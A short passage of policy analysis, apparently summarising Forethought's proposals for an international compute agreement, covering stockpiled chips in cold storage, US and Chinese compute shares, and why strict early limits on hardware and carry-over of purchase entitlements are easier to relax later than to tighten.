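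This threat would not reach chips in what Forethought calls cold storage. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's compute in 2040 and China has 20%, but their shares of the stored chips match their shares from before the agreement, 80% and 8%. If both sides destroyed each other's data centres, the American advantage would grow from less than 2:1 to 10:1. Each government would therefore have a strong reason to store more chips, and expiring purchase rights would give it a respectable excuse for buying chips it did not yet need.

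Forethought tentatively favours restricting hardware at first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add chips later if this proved safe, but would be reluctant to destroy valuable data centres they had already built. Carry-over rules present a similar choice. An authority that starts with strict limits on saving can relax them for future entitlements without taking anything from anyone. If it starts with unlimited saving and later restricts it, it will face holders who regard their savings as property, as Ukraine regarded its Kyoto units.
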